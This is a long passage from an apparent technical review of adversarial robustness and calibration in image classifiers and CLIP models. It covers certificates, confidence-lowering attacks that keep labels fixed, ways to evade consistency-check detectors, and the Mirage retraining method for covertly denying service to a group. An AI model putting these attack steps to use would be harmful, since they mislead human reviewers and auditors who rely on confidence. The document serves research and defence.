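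A single constant for the whole network also ignores differences between images. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) calculate a safe distance for each image. They choose a radius R around the image and, for each rival class, find the fastest rate at which the top class's lead could shrink anywhere within R. Dividing the lead by this rate gives the distance at which that rival could first catch up. The smallest of these distances is safe, provided it doesn't exceed R. They pick the R that gives the largest safe distance.

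This method tracks the differences between logits, so changes that all logits share cancel out. It also suits classifiers whose logits are nearly constant within each class's region and change sharply at the borders, because the sharp borders determine a global constant even for images far from them. In Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments, the local limits were up to 8 times smaller than the global ones, which makes the guaranteed distances correspondingly longer. However, they derive the limits only for kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer, because the computation grows rapidly with depth.

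A class other than the runner-up may be the first that could overtake the predicted class. Suppose a classifier predicts beach, with a score 2 higher than harbor's and 3 higher than island's. If beach's lead shrinks by at most 1 per unit of image change over harbor and at most 2 over island, island could catch up at a distance of 1.5, but harbor couldn't until 2. A safe distance calculated from the runner-up alone would be 2, which is too long.

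### Does the margin track the distance to a flip?

Even if a logit margin doesn't reveal the distance to a flip, it might still show which of a model's images are easiest to flip. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) test this in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*. They call the size of the smallest perturbation that flips the predicted class the input margin, and a model margin-consistent if its logit margins rank images in the same order as its input margins.

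Only a margin-consistent model, in which images with larger logit margins are also harder to flip, has a logit-margin threshold for every attack budget that perfectly separates the images an attacker can flip from those that are safe. Suppose that, of two images, the one with the larger logit margin has the smaller input margin, meaning that a smaller perturbation can flip it. If the budget falls between the two input margins, the attacker can flip only this image, but any threshold high enough to flag it also flags the safe one.

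Computing exact input margins is infeasible for deep networks, so Ngnawé and colleagues estimated them with an attack that searches for the smallest input change needed to flip the predicted class. They used 10,000 test images on each of 32 models trained to resist attacks. Of these models, 19 were trained on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The researchers compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. A τ of 0.8 means that 90% of image pairs are in the same order.

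For 30 of the models, τ was between 0.68 and 0.85. On these models, the logit margin was good at identifying images that an attack with a budget of 8/255 could flip. The probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable image had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen safe one (the AUROC, or area under the ROC curve) was 0.93 to 0.98, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A threshold that caught 95% of the vulnerable images also flagged 12% to 33% of the safe ones.

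On the other two models, τ was only 0.28 and 0.43, and the same kind of threshold flagged about 83% of the safe images. One of the two had 64% accuracy under attack, among the best on CIFAR-10, so a robust model can still have uninformative margins. Both models came from training methods designed to enlarge the input margin directly, which may partly explain the low τ. But another model from one of these methods had a τ of 0.66 when the attack limit applied to the perturbation's length instead of the largest pixel change.

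A small Lipschitz constant limits how large the logit margin can be at a given distance from a flip, but the margin can be far below that limit, so a small constant doesn't make a model margin-consistent. If the limit is 5 logits per unit of distance, an image 1 unit from a flip may have a margin of 4 while another, 2 units away, has a margin of 1. Ngnawé and colleagues suspect that margins track distance when the layers before the last one stretch all distances near the class borders by about the same factor. In their measurements, the distance between an image's internal features and those of its nearest flipped version correlated with both the logit margin and the image's distance from a flip.

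The features of the two weak models still contained some of the missing information. A small extra network, trained on 5,000 images to predict the input margin from these features, raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 for one model and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the other.

Margins are much less useful for comparing models. On CIFAR-10, the margin threshold that caught 95% of vulnerable images was 1.20 for one ResNet-18 and 11.04 for another. An image with a margin of 5 would count as safe on the first network but vulnerable on the second. A larger average margin is therefore not evidence that one model resists flips better than another, unless we also know how far the same attack moves each model's logits.

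All 32 models had some form of adversarial training. In an ordinary network, an attacker can flip nearly every image at these budgets, which leaves few safe images to identify by logit margin. Ngnawé and colleagues also tested five ImageNet models trained to resist attacks, using 1,000 images, and found τ between 0.63 and 0.78. The only vision transformer among them had the lowest value. These results don't show that margins track distance in a standard CLIP model.

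### A no-flip certificate for mild changes

The size of an image change is often a poor guide to its effect on the logits. Kalita and Singh found that JPEG compression moved CIFAR-10 images by an average length of 9.3 and flipped 21.7% of predictions. Making the images 10% brighter moved them twice as far, 19.1, but flipped only 2.8%. They therefore measure logit changes directly and use conformal prediction, a method that turns measurements on one set of images into a guarantee for new ones. Their certificate works as follows:

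1. Collect calibration images from the same source as the images to certify. They don't need labels.
2. Apply six mild changes to each: a 2° rotation, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Record the longest logit change and multiply it by √2.
3. Choose a tolerated failure rate, β, and sort the results from smallest to largest. With 1,000 images and a β of 5%, the threshold is the 951st value.
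4. Certify a new image if its clean margin is above the threshold.

If one of the six changes flips a certified image, then by the flip inequality √2 times the image's logit change is at least its margin, and so is above the threshold. Before anyone measures it, the new image is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. Only the top 50 places are above the threshold, so the probability that the new image is certified and one of the changes flips it is at most 50/1,001, just under 5%. The certificate requires neither a Lipschitz constant nor running the network on altered versions of the new image.

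Kalita and Singh tested it in 84 runs, with seven networks on four datasets and three random seeds each. The share of images that were certified and still flipped never exceeded β:

| Tolerated failure rate β | Images certified | Certified and flipped, average | Certified and flipped, worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.00% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

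The absence of violations is weaker evidence than it appears. The guarantee limits the share of all images that are both certified and flipped. With the limit set at 5%, the convolutional networks certified only 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images on average, and a network certifying that few would meet the guarantee even if every certified image flipped. The low flip rate among certified images, about one in a thousand at the 5% limit, is more convincing. Transformers on STL-10, a set of larger photos, certified 63.5% of images because their margins were large compared with their logit changes.

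The certificate doesn't protect against an attacker. It assumes that the six changes move the logits of new images about as far as they moved those of the calibration images, but an attacker looks for a perturbation that moves them unusually far. The proof would still work if one of the changes in step 2 were an attack, but the guarantee would then cover only that attack, and a stronger one could still flip certified images. The guarantee also no longer holds if new images come from a different source. When Kalita and Singh tested corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the threshold from clean images certified at most 0.8% of them, and none of those flipped.

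### Why a guaranteed label leaves confidence exposed

A classifier can lose almost all its confidence in a label even when the margin guarantees that the label holds. For example, a classifier with 169 classes, a margin of 10 and equal rival logits has a confidence of 0.992. By the flip inequality, no logit change shorter than 7.07 can flip its label. But a change just under that length can lower the top logit by 7.05 and raise every rival logit by 0.04, which cuts the confidence to 0.098.

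A Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound on confidence. After a perturbation of length d, the margin is still at least m − √2 × L × d, and the softmax limits convert this minimum margin into a minimum confidence. As d approaches the guaranteed distance, the minimum margin approaches zero and the minimum confidence falls toward 1 divided by the number of classes.

Randomized smoothing gives narrower limits without a Lipschitz constant for the network. The user adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, runs the network on each copy and averages the outputs. A small perturbation barely changes the overall distribution of noisy copies, so it can change their average output only by a limited amount, whatever the network does. For an average confidence p, noise with standard deviation σ and a perturbation of length d, the new confidence is between

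Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + d/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Suppose the smoothed confidence in beach is 0.844 and the perturbation has length 0.25. With σ = 0.5, the confidence stays between 0.70 and 0.93. With σ = 0.25, the range is 0.50 to 0.98. In both cases beach keeps more than half the probability, so its label is safe, but the second guarantee allows the confidence to fall by two fifths. More noise narrows the range but makes images harder to recognize. The guarantee also covers only the averaged classifier, not the original network.

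*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) uses two bounds of this kind from Kumar and colleagues (2020). One is computed from only the average confidence. The other also takes into account how confidence varies across the noisy copies, and Emde and colleagues find it much tighter.

### Certified calibration

Emde and colleagues use the limits on each image's confidence to calculate how badly an attack could damage calibration over a whole test set of images whose labels are guaranteed. They first use the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, where correctness is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. Since the attack can't change the labels, the score is worst when every correctly labeled image has its lowest possible confidence and every wrongly labeled image has its highest.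 If an image's confidence can range from 0.6 to 0.9, its squared difference is at most 0.16 if the label is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

The worst expected calibration error is harder to find, because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin and a tiny change can push an image into another bin. Emde and colleagues search for the combination of bins and confidences that makes the error largest. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 for models with close to the best certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of images whose label is both correct and guaranteed.

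| Length of the perturbation | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy, % | 83–86 | 74–78 | 56–59 | 35–38 |
| Worst calibration error found, adversarial training, % | 10.90 | 27.83 | 49.30 | 56.36 |
| Worst calibration error found, training against Brier attacks, % | 9.97 | 27.07 | 41.32 | 52.13 |
| Worst calibration error found, training against calibration-error attacks, % | 10.06 | 27.22 | 42.16 | 47.08 |

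A perturbation of length 0.50, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each pixel value by about 2.3 out of 255. Even for this small change, the limits on confidence allow a calibration error of 49% among images whose labels can't flip. The last two rows come from models trained further on images perturbed to damage their calibration. This training helped mainly at the larger lengths, and on ImageNet the difference was only 1% to 2%.

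The calibration errors in the table are estimates, not guarantees. The search may miss the worst combination, so the true maximum could be higher. On the other hand, the limits on confidence may be wider than any real attack could reach. The worst-case Brier score has an exact formula, so it doesn't depend on a search.

### Consistency checks as attack detectors

Another defense, by Kalita and Singh, tries to detect attacked images by applying the same six mild changes to an image and calculating a consistency score. The score gives equal weight to the share of changes that leave the label the same and to 1 minus the average change in confidence. An attacked image may sit in a small region where the classifier picks the wrong class, so slight blur or compression can undo the attack and lower the score.

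On unattacked images, the score is a poor replacement for confidence. It was worse at identifying misclassified images in every family of models, by 0.057 in AUROC for convolutional networks that kept their ImageNet features, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. The image's margin already indicates most of what the score measures, because labels that flip under mild changes mostly have small margins.

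The score was more useful against PGD attacks on 14 CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives the AUROC for telling clean images from attacked ones.

| Budget | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Consistency score | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Movement of the internal embedding under the six changes | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The confidence detector scores below 0.5 because it treats low confidence as suspicious, while these attacks make the network very confident in a wrong class. Treating high confidence as suspicious instead would raise its scores to 0.63, 0.90 and 0.98, which beats the consistency score at the two larger budgets. But that rule would fail against an attack that lowers confidence, so the defender would have to know in advance whether the attacker aims to raise or lower it.

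An attacker who knows about the check can include it in the loss. Kalita and Singh tested this on four of the networks with an attack that raises the cross-entropy and also rewards inputs whose label and confidence stay stable under the six changes.

| Budget | Weight on stability | Attacks that changed the label | AUROC of the consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
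| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

With a weight of 5, the attacked images looked more stable than clean ones, but few of them had changed label. Kalita and Singh conclude that this attacker can rarely fool both the network and the check at once. But in the middle setting, at 8/255, the attack still changed 86% of labels while the detector's AUROC fell to 0.67. They tried only one form of this loss, with 20 steps, and do not claim that the check would withstand a stronger attack.

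All these attacks try to change the label. Kalita and Singh did not test an attack that only lowers confidence. Such an attack often narrows the margin too, so the mild changes might flip the label more often and reduce the consistency score.

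## Experiments that lower confidence while holding the label fixed

An attacker can keep every predicted label the same by checking the label after each change to the image and undoing any change that flips it. Accuracy is then unaffected, so a user who monitors only accuracy won't notice the attack. Researchers have built several attacks that use this check, and these attacks show how far a trained network's confidence can fall while its predicted label stays the same.

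### Reversing the order of confidence

Selective prediction means accepting only predictions above a confidence threshold, as the sorting program described earlier does. Coverage is the share of predictions that pass, and selective error is the error rate among those. For example, one ResNet18 mislabels about 5% of all CIFAR-10 images, but only 0.5% of the 80% it is most confident about.

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, attack this use of confidence. They lower it for correct predictions and raise it for wrong ones, so that a threshold lets the wrong ones through. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) credits them with the first attack of this kind. It treats each image as follows:

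1. Compute the gradient of the confidence with respect to the pixels and keep only the signs.
2. If the prediction is correct, move every pixel by one fixed step in the direction that lowers confidence. If it is wrong, move every pixel the other way.
3. Run the target model on the new image. If the label is the same, stop.
4. If the label has changed, halve the step and try again, up to 15 times. If no step works, return the original image.

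The white-box version of the attack uses the target classifier's own gradient. The black-box version uses the gradient from a group of ten ResNet50 networks and queries the target only for its predicted label.

Galil and El-Yaniv tested five networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They measured the damage by averaging the selective error over all levels of coverage. If confidence ordered the images at random, this average would equal the overall error rate, e. The worst order ranks every wrong prediction above every correct one, which gives an average of e × (1 − ln e). The table shows this average in percent.

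| Network | Overall error | Clean | Black-box, budget 12.75/255 | White-box, budget 1.3/255 | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 24.0 | 7.0 | 45.7 | 55.5 | 58.2 |
| DenseNet161 | 22.9 | 6.7 | 36.0 | 52.2 | 56.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 22.3 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 55.3 | 55.8 |
| VGG16 | 26.5 | 8.1 | 29.8 | 57.2 | 61.7 |
| MobileNetV2 | 28.2 | 9.0 | 31.8 | 62.5 | 63.8 |

The white-box attack on EfficientNet-B0 came within half a percentage point of the worst possible ranking of images by confidence. If a user had accepted only the 20% of images with the highest confidence, almost all of their labels would have been wrong. Even the black-box attacks made ranking by confidence worse than ranking at random. They affected ResNet50 most, probably because the surrogates had the same architecture.

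After the halving, the white-box budget allowed an average step of only about half a unit on the 0 to 255 scale. Ordinary image files store whole units, so saving the attacked image would erase any step smaller than half a unit. An attacker with this budget would often have to feed unrounded numbers directly into the network. The black-box budget is large enough to avoid this problem.

Other measures of confidence were also vulnerable. The white-box attack raised the average selective error of an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of ten ResNet50 networks, from 6.3% to 51.1%. SelectiveNet has a separate output that learns which images to reject. With a VGG16 backbone on CIFAR-10, its error among accepted images rose from 0.67% to 7.72% when the attack targeted this output, and to 8.29% when the attack targeted the softmax probability.

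Galil and El-Yaniv conclude that standard adversarial training gives no significant protection. Their results support this at the larger white-box budget, where an adversarially trained EfficientNet-B0 had an average selective error of 57.0%, slightly above the ordinary network's 55.3%. But at a tenth of that budget, its error was 14.5%, about half the ordinary network's 29.2%.

The attacker also has to know which predictions are wrong, and this takes either the true labels or a more accurate model's predictions. Lowering confidence on every image doesn't require this knowledge, but it harms selective prediction less. If all confidences fall but keep their order, the user can restore the old coverage and selective error by lowering the threshold.

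### Four calibration attacks

Obadinma and colleagues use the same label check in attacks that take many steps. They define four forms:

- The underconfidence attack lowers confidence on every image.
- The overconfidence attack raises it on every image.
- The maximum miscalibration attack lowers it on correctly labeled images and raises it on the others.
- The random confidence attack picks a target for each image at random and moves confidence up or down towards it.

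Only the maximum miscalibration attack needs the true labels. The random attack produces more plausible confidences than the other attacks, but they no longer help much in telling which predictions are correct.

The loss for lowering confidence is the gap between the top two probabilities. The loss for raising it is 1 minus the top probability. Either way, the attack stops when the loss drops below 0.01.

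The black-box version builds on Square Attack, which recolors square patches at random positions and keeps the changes that help. It uses the model's probabilities but not its gradients. Obadinma and colleagues removed Square Attack's opening perturbation, which tended to flip labels, and ran the attack for 1,000 rounds instead of the usual 10,000. The white-box version runs ten steps of PGD. A full PGD step often flips the label, and the attack would make little progress if it rejected every such step, so Obadinma and colleagues applied only a random part of each step.

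The attacks targeted ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a Base-size vision transformer with 16-pixel patches. The images came from CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (101 kinds of object) and GTSRB (43 kinds of German traffic sign). Each main test used 500 images and three separately trained copies of the model, with a perturbation budget of 12.75/255. The table shows results for the underconfidence attack, and "queries" means the number of times the black-box attack ran the model.

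| | Accuracy | Confidence, clean | Black-box | White-box | ECE, clean | Black-box | White-box | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.881 | 0.916 | 0.465 | 0.747 | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.213 | 43 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 0.935 | 0.882 | 0.404 | 0.671 | 0.064 | 0.572 | 0.277 | 62 |
| Caltech-101, ResNet | 0.966 | 0.936 | 0.605 | 0.599 | 0.035 | 0.361 | 0.388 | 260 |
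| Caltech-101, ViT | 0.961 | 0.825 | 0.536 | 0.472 | 0.137 | 0.426 | 0.489 | 274 |
| GTSRB, ResNet | 0.972 | 0.980 | 0.591 | 0.752 | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.233 | 103 |
| GTSRB, ViT | 0.947 | 0.922 | 0.498 | 0.641 | 0.040 | 0.459 | 0.321 | 88 |

On CIFAR-100, the black-box attack roughly halved the average confidence of both models without changing any predicted labels, and half of the attacks finished within a few dozen queries. The white-box attack uses more information about the model but was less effective on two of the three datasets. Obadinma and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that the label stay fixed, because the PGD steps that would change confidence most are also the most likely to change the label.

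Average confidence stayed far above its minimum of 1/K, where K is the number of classes, so the calibration error stayed far below its upper bound of 1 − q/K, where q is the accuracy. For the ResNet on CIFAR-100, the maximum miscalibration attack reached a calibration error of 0.606, compared with an upper bound of 0.991.

The loss explains the shortfall better than the limited number of rounds does, because a near-tie between the top two classes satisfies the loss even if confidence is still just under 0.5. The averages of 0.465 and 0.404 on CIFAR-100 fit this pattern. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the number of rounds, but they also found that the error leveled off after about 500 rounds, half of what they allowed.

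### ResNet compared with ViT

After the underconfidence attack, the ViT had lower confidence and a higher calibration error than the ResNet on all three datasets. But it also started with lower confidence, so this doesn't show that it is more vulnerable in general. Under the black-box attack, the ViT's average confidence fell by more than the ResNet's on CIFAR-100 (0.48 against 0.45) and GTSRB (0.42 against 0.39), but by less on Caltech-101 (0.29 against 0.33). Neither model consistently took more queries to attack. The two models also had different pretraining data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

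Model size had little effect on average confidence after the attack. On CIFAR-100, the black-box underconfidence attack lowered average confidence to 0.446 for ResNet-18, 0.465 for ResNet-50 and 0.473 for ResNet-152. It lowered it to 0.404 for ViT-Base and 0.444 for ViT-Large. The attack mostly needed more queries on the larger models, with a median of 77 for ViT-Large and 62 for ViT-Base.

The other three black-box attacks gave these results on CIFAR-100:

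| Attack | ResNet confidence | ResNet ECE | ViT confidence | ViT ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0.996 | 0.124 | 0.974 | 0.043 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.502 | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.616 |
| Random confidence | 0.514 | 0.558 | 0.471 | 0.549 |

The overconfidence attack improved the ViT's calibration. The clean model was underconfident, with a confidence of 0.882 and an accuracy of 0.935, so raising its confidence brought the two closer together.

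Lowering confidence also takes fewer queries than raising it. Obadinma and colleagues took images with a confidence near 0.9 and moved it by ten points in either direction. On CIFAR-100, lowering it took an average of 8.5 queries for the ResNet and 20 for the ViT, while raising it took 36.5 and 884. Part of the difference arises because raising confidence requires a larger change in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Going from 0.9 down to 0.8 changes the log-odds by 0.8, while going up to 0.99, where the ResNet images ended on average, changes them by 2.4.

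### A referral threshold under attack

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images, 900 of them correctly, and sends every image with a confidence below 0.8 to a human reviewer. Neither attack changes a label, so accuracy stays at 90%.

| | Accepted, right | Accepted, wrong | Sent to the reviewer | Error among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 800 | 20 | 180 | 2.4% |
| Underconfidence | 100 | 5 | 895 | 4.8% |
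| Maximum miscalibration | 100 | 90 | 810 | 47.4% |

At one minute per image, the underconfidence attack increases the reviewer's work from 3 hours to about 15. If the reviewer corrects every wrong label, final errors drop from 20 to 5. The attack lowers accuracy only if the reviewer falls behind or starts approving labels without looking. The maximum miscalibration attack creates almost as much work and also raises final errors to 90, because most of the wrong labels never reach the reviewer.

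Obadinma and colleagues point to real software that marks chest X-rays as normal when its confidence is high, and to security tools that send alerts based on confidence. They did not attack these systems, and their experiments measure confidence and calibration, not decisions based on confidence.

### The label check covers only one model

A perturbation that preserves the label on one model may change it on another. Obadinma and colleagues computed underconfidence attacks on the ViT and applied them to an ensemble that averages the ViT's and the ResNet's probabilities. The PGD version lowered the ensemble's average confidence on CIFAR-100 from 0.920 to 0.637 but raised its calibration error only from 0.028 to 0.048, so the attack could initially be mistaken for a failure.

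Average confidence and accuracy can't differ by more than the calibration error. The ensemble's accuracy was therefore at least 0.892 before the attack and at most 0.685 after it. Calibration stayed good because accuracy fell along with confidence. The attack had checked only that the ViT's predicted label stayed the same, and it changed some of the ensemble's predicted labels.

Adding noise to the images can have a similar effect. In a test on 100 CIFAR-100 images, randomized smoothing, the averaging method behind the certified limits on confidence and calibration, gave attacked and clean images similar guaranteed confidences. But its average certified accuracy was 74% on clean images and 59% on those from the underconfidence attack. This is likely because the attack moves images close to a class border, where a little noise can change the label.

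### Detecting and repairing attacked confidence

Detectors built for ordinary attacks work less well on underconfidence attacks. Obadinma and colleagues tested three of them on the ResNet. On CIFAR-100, the detectors' AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00 for the original Square Attack, but 0.54, 0.71 and 0.90 for its underconfidence version. But on traffic signs, they still detected the white-box underconfidence attack with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.95. Heat maps of the image regions behind each prediction hardly changed under attack, so inspecting them visually is a weak check.

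Obadinma and colleagues also compared ways to keep a model calibrated under the black-box maximum miscalibration attack, including two of their own. Calibration attack adversarial training trains the model on images from both the underconfidence and the overconfidence attack. Compression scaling adjusts a trained model's output by moving all confidences into a narrow, high range. The table shows the results on CIFAR-100.

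| Defense | ResNet accuracy | ECE, clean | ECE, attacked | ViT accuracy | ECE, clean | ECE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.606 | 0.935 | 0.064 | 0.616 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.880 | 0.034 | 0.643 | 0.938 | 0.014 | 0.568 |
| Spline recalibration | 0.876 | 0.020 | 0.681 | 0.938 | 0.023 | 0.405 |
| Adversarial Attack on Attackers | 0.880 | 0.038 | 0.225 | 0.938 | 0.106 | 0.200 |
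| Adversarial training | 0.790 | 0.035 | 0.431 | 0.886 | 0.066 | 0.519 |
| Calibration attack adversarial training | 0.842 | 0.048 | 0.504 | 0.922 | 0.026 | 0.537 |
| Compression scaling | 0.880 | 0.051 | 0.218 | 0.938 | 0.044 | 0.137 |

Temperature scaling divides the logits by one fitted number, and spline recalibration fits a curve that maps old confidences to new ones. Both improved calibration on clean images, but attacked images need a different correction, and temperature scaling did almost nothing against the attack.

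Adversarial training lowered the ResNet's accuracy by nine percentage points, and its calibration error under attack was still 0.431. Training on calibration attacks reduced accuracy less but also gave less protection. Three heavily defended networks from a public robustness ranking did better, with calibration errors between 0.209 and 0.248 under attack. But their accuracy was only 62% to 69%, and their calibration error was already between 0.137 and 0.190 on clean images.

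Adversarial Attack on Attackers alters the logits slightly to send query-based attacks in the wrong direction. It worked well in this test, but it should offer little protection against an attacker who computes the perturbation on a surrogate model and so doesn't rely on the defended model's outputs. On the ViT, it also raised the calibration error on clean inputs from 0.064 to 0.106.

Compression scaling has the best figures in the table, partly because calibration error compares average confidence with accuracy. The method assumes that the model is accurate, so low confidences are probably caused by an attack. It divides the confidence scale into 15 bins and moves every prediction into the top three or four. With three bins, every confidence ends up at 0.8 or above. Average confidence would again be close to accuracy, but in the referral example the classifier would accept all 1,000 images,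 including the 100 it got wrong, and the threshold would no longer send any to the reviewer.

Obadinma and colleagues suggest rejecting a fixed share of images with the lowest confidence instead. That works only if wrong predictions still rank near the bottom. They expect this because raising confidence is inefficient, but their results for the ResNet on CIFAR-100 cast doubt on that expectation. The overconfidence attack brought average confidence to 0.996 at an accuracy of 0.881, so even the wrong predictions must have averaged at least 0.966. Compression scaling largely keeps the order of the confidences, so it can't move wrong predictions back below the correct ones.

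### The inverse adversarial attack

The underconfidence loss pulls the runner-up towards the top class. Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, instead aim for a state in which the correct class leads slightly and all its rivals are level. Their loss is the cross-entropy with the correct label plus λ times the cross-entropy with a uniform distribution, in which every class has probability 1/K. The first term holds the correct class on top, and the second flattens the probabilities. With the derivative set to zero, the loss is lowest at

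- correct class: (1 + λ/K) / (1 + λ)
- each other class: (λ/K) / (1 + λ)

With K = 10 classes and λ = 5, the target probability is 0.25 for the correct class and 0.083 for each of the others. The logit margin is then ln(1 + K/λ), or 1.1. With 1,000 classes and the same λ, the target confidence is 0.17 and the margin is 5.3. In principle, the attack can therefore lower confidence much further than a near-tie between two classes would, while leaving the label less easily changed.

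A ResNet50 labeled one ImageNet photo of a dog "Samoyed" with 40.1% confidence. With a budget of 0.03 (about 7.7/255), the inverse attack lowered the confidence to 2.3% without changing the label. An ordinary attack with the same budget changed the label to "Eskimo" with 76% confidence.

The inverse attack encourages the correct label but doesn't enforce it, because it has no step that rejects label changes. Cheng and colleagues argue that the label is always correct at the minimum of the loss, but they concede that the search may not reach that minimum. In their tests with a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell as λ rose, and they chose a λ of 5 as a compromise. If the model mislabels the clean image, the attack may correct the error, because the first term of the loss pushes the prediction towards the correct class.

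In inverse adversarial training, Cheng and colleagues recompute these images as the model learns and train it to label them correctly with high confidence. They report that this defends against the inverse attack, and that combining it with ordinary adversarial training produces a robust, well-calibrated model. It is still unclear how the inverse attack compares with the underconfidence attack. The posted version of the paper has tables for this comparison, but their cells are empty.

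### Lowering confidence to refuse service

The owner of a model can lower its confidence by retraining it instead of altering images. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them. It retrains its model to be unsure about them, then uses that uncertainty as an excuse to put them through slow reviews or ask for extra documents. The model's labels stay accurate, so an audit of accuracy doesn't detect the change. The paper documents no real institution that has done this.

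The Mirage method further trains an ordinary calibrated model. Outside the target group, it uses the normal cross-entropy loss. Inside the group, it trains the model towards a nearly uniform distribution that gives the correct class an extra probability of ε (here a training setting, not an attack budget). The inverse attack aims for the same distribution, with ε equal to 1/(1 + λ), but it changes the image, while in Mirage the owner changes the model.

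They tested this on two image datasets and two tabular datasets of personal data. The target confidence in the table is ε + (1 − ε)/K.

| Task | Target group | Share of data | Aimed-for confidence | Accuracy in the group, before and after | ECE, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of object, 20 classes | Willow trees | 1.0% | 0.19 | 91.98%, 92.15% | 0.066, 0.182 |
| Age of a face, 12 classes | White male faces | 22.9% | 0.22 | 61.68%, 61.75% | 0.067, 0.173 |
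| Loan repayment, 2 classes | Under 35, credit score under 600, home improvement loan | 2.2% | 0.60 | 93.61%, 93.73% | 0.009, 0.029 |
| Income over $50,000, 2 classes | Married, professional job | 8.4% | 0.55 | 76.32%, 76.25% | 0.011, 0.023 |

Accuracy in the target groups barely changed. In the two-class loan task, where confidence in the predicted class can't fall below 0.5, the intended confidence was 0.60. At that level, a confidence threshold of 0.8 would mean refusing nearly everyone in the group.

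The result for willow trees calls for some caution because changing the confidence of 1% of predictions can change the calibration error by at most 0.02, yet the error rose by 0.116. Either the retraining also changed confidence on other images, or the calibration test contained a much larger share of willows than the full dataset.

Outsiders can also make a classifier decline inputs. Rabanser and colleagues cite work by Lorenz and colleagues (2023) in which an attacker poisons the training data so that the classifier hands many inputs to a costly fallback, such as a human.

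Rabanser and colleagues propose a calibration audit to catch dishonest owners. The auditor supplies labeled test data, and the owner calculates the gap between confidence and accuracy in each confidence bin. Mirage is detectable because it leaves a bin in which confidence is far below accuracy. For the willow trees, the gap in that bin was 0.58. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof lets the auditor verify that the figures come from the owner's committed model without seeing its parameters.

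The proof took 0.42 seconds per applicant for the small loan model but 333 seconds per image for the ResNet-50 that estimates age. At that rate, 1,000 images would take almost four days. A large gap doesn't prove intent, because models can be badly calibrated by accident. The auditor's data must also include enough people from the target group. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of these people from the test data, the attack became much harder to detect.

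## A universal infrared perturbation: larger similarity loss, fewer flips

An attack can lower confidence without changing the label even if it isn't designed to preserve the label. In AirflowAttack, Su and colleagues added one fixed pattern to thousands of infrared aerial and satellite images and counted how often five CLIP models changed their predictions. ViT-L/14 lost the most cosine similarity to the correct captions but changed its predictions least often. Su and colleagues suggest that ViT-L/14 has wider margins, but they did not measure them, and the pattern may have transferred badly to a model unlike the one they computed it on.

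### What the attack lowers

The pattern imitates the faint, smooth texture that turbulent warm air leaves in infrared images. An optimizer adjusts it using one surrogate model, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on 48,616 captioned infrared images.

For each training image, the optimizer takes the class that the surrogate predicts on the clean image and divides that class's probability under attack by its clean probability. It minimizes the average of these ratios, while another loss term keeps the pattern looking like airflow. Su and colleagues also define a margin term that would push the correct caption below the highest-scoring incorrect one, but they give it a weight of zero, so the loss does not directly reward flips.

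The ratio also gives less weight in the optimization to images whose confidence has already dropped. When the clean class falls to a fifth of its original probability, the ratio scales the cross-entropy gradient down to a fifth, whether or not the label has changed. With a margin loss, the gradient on the top two logits would not shrink.

This description follows the paper's appendix, which gives the loss as implemented. The main text has a different loss, based on captions. Minimizing that loss as written would raise the probability of the correct caption instead of lowering it.

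### Flip rates on scenes and captions

One of the five models is the surrogate, and four are ViT-B/32s. OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP, and RemoteCLIP and GeoRSCLIP are versions of CLIP adapted to remote sensing images, which are taken from aircraft and satellites. In the scene test, each model chose a scene class for each of 9,720 images. In the caption test, each model chose the nearest of 1,000 captions for each of 1,000 images.

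| Backbone | Scene labels flipped | Nearest captions flipped | Average fall in cosine to the correct caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 38.3% | 94.4% | 0.223 |
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 (surrogate) | 54.2% | 98.1% | 0.149 |
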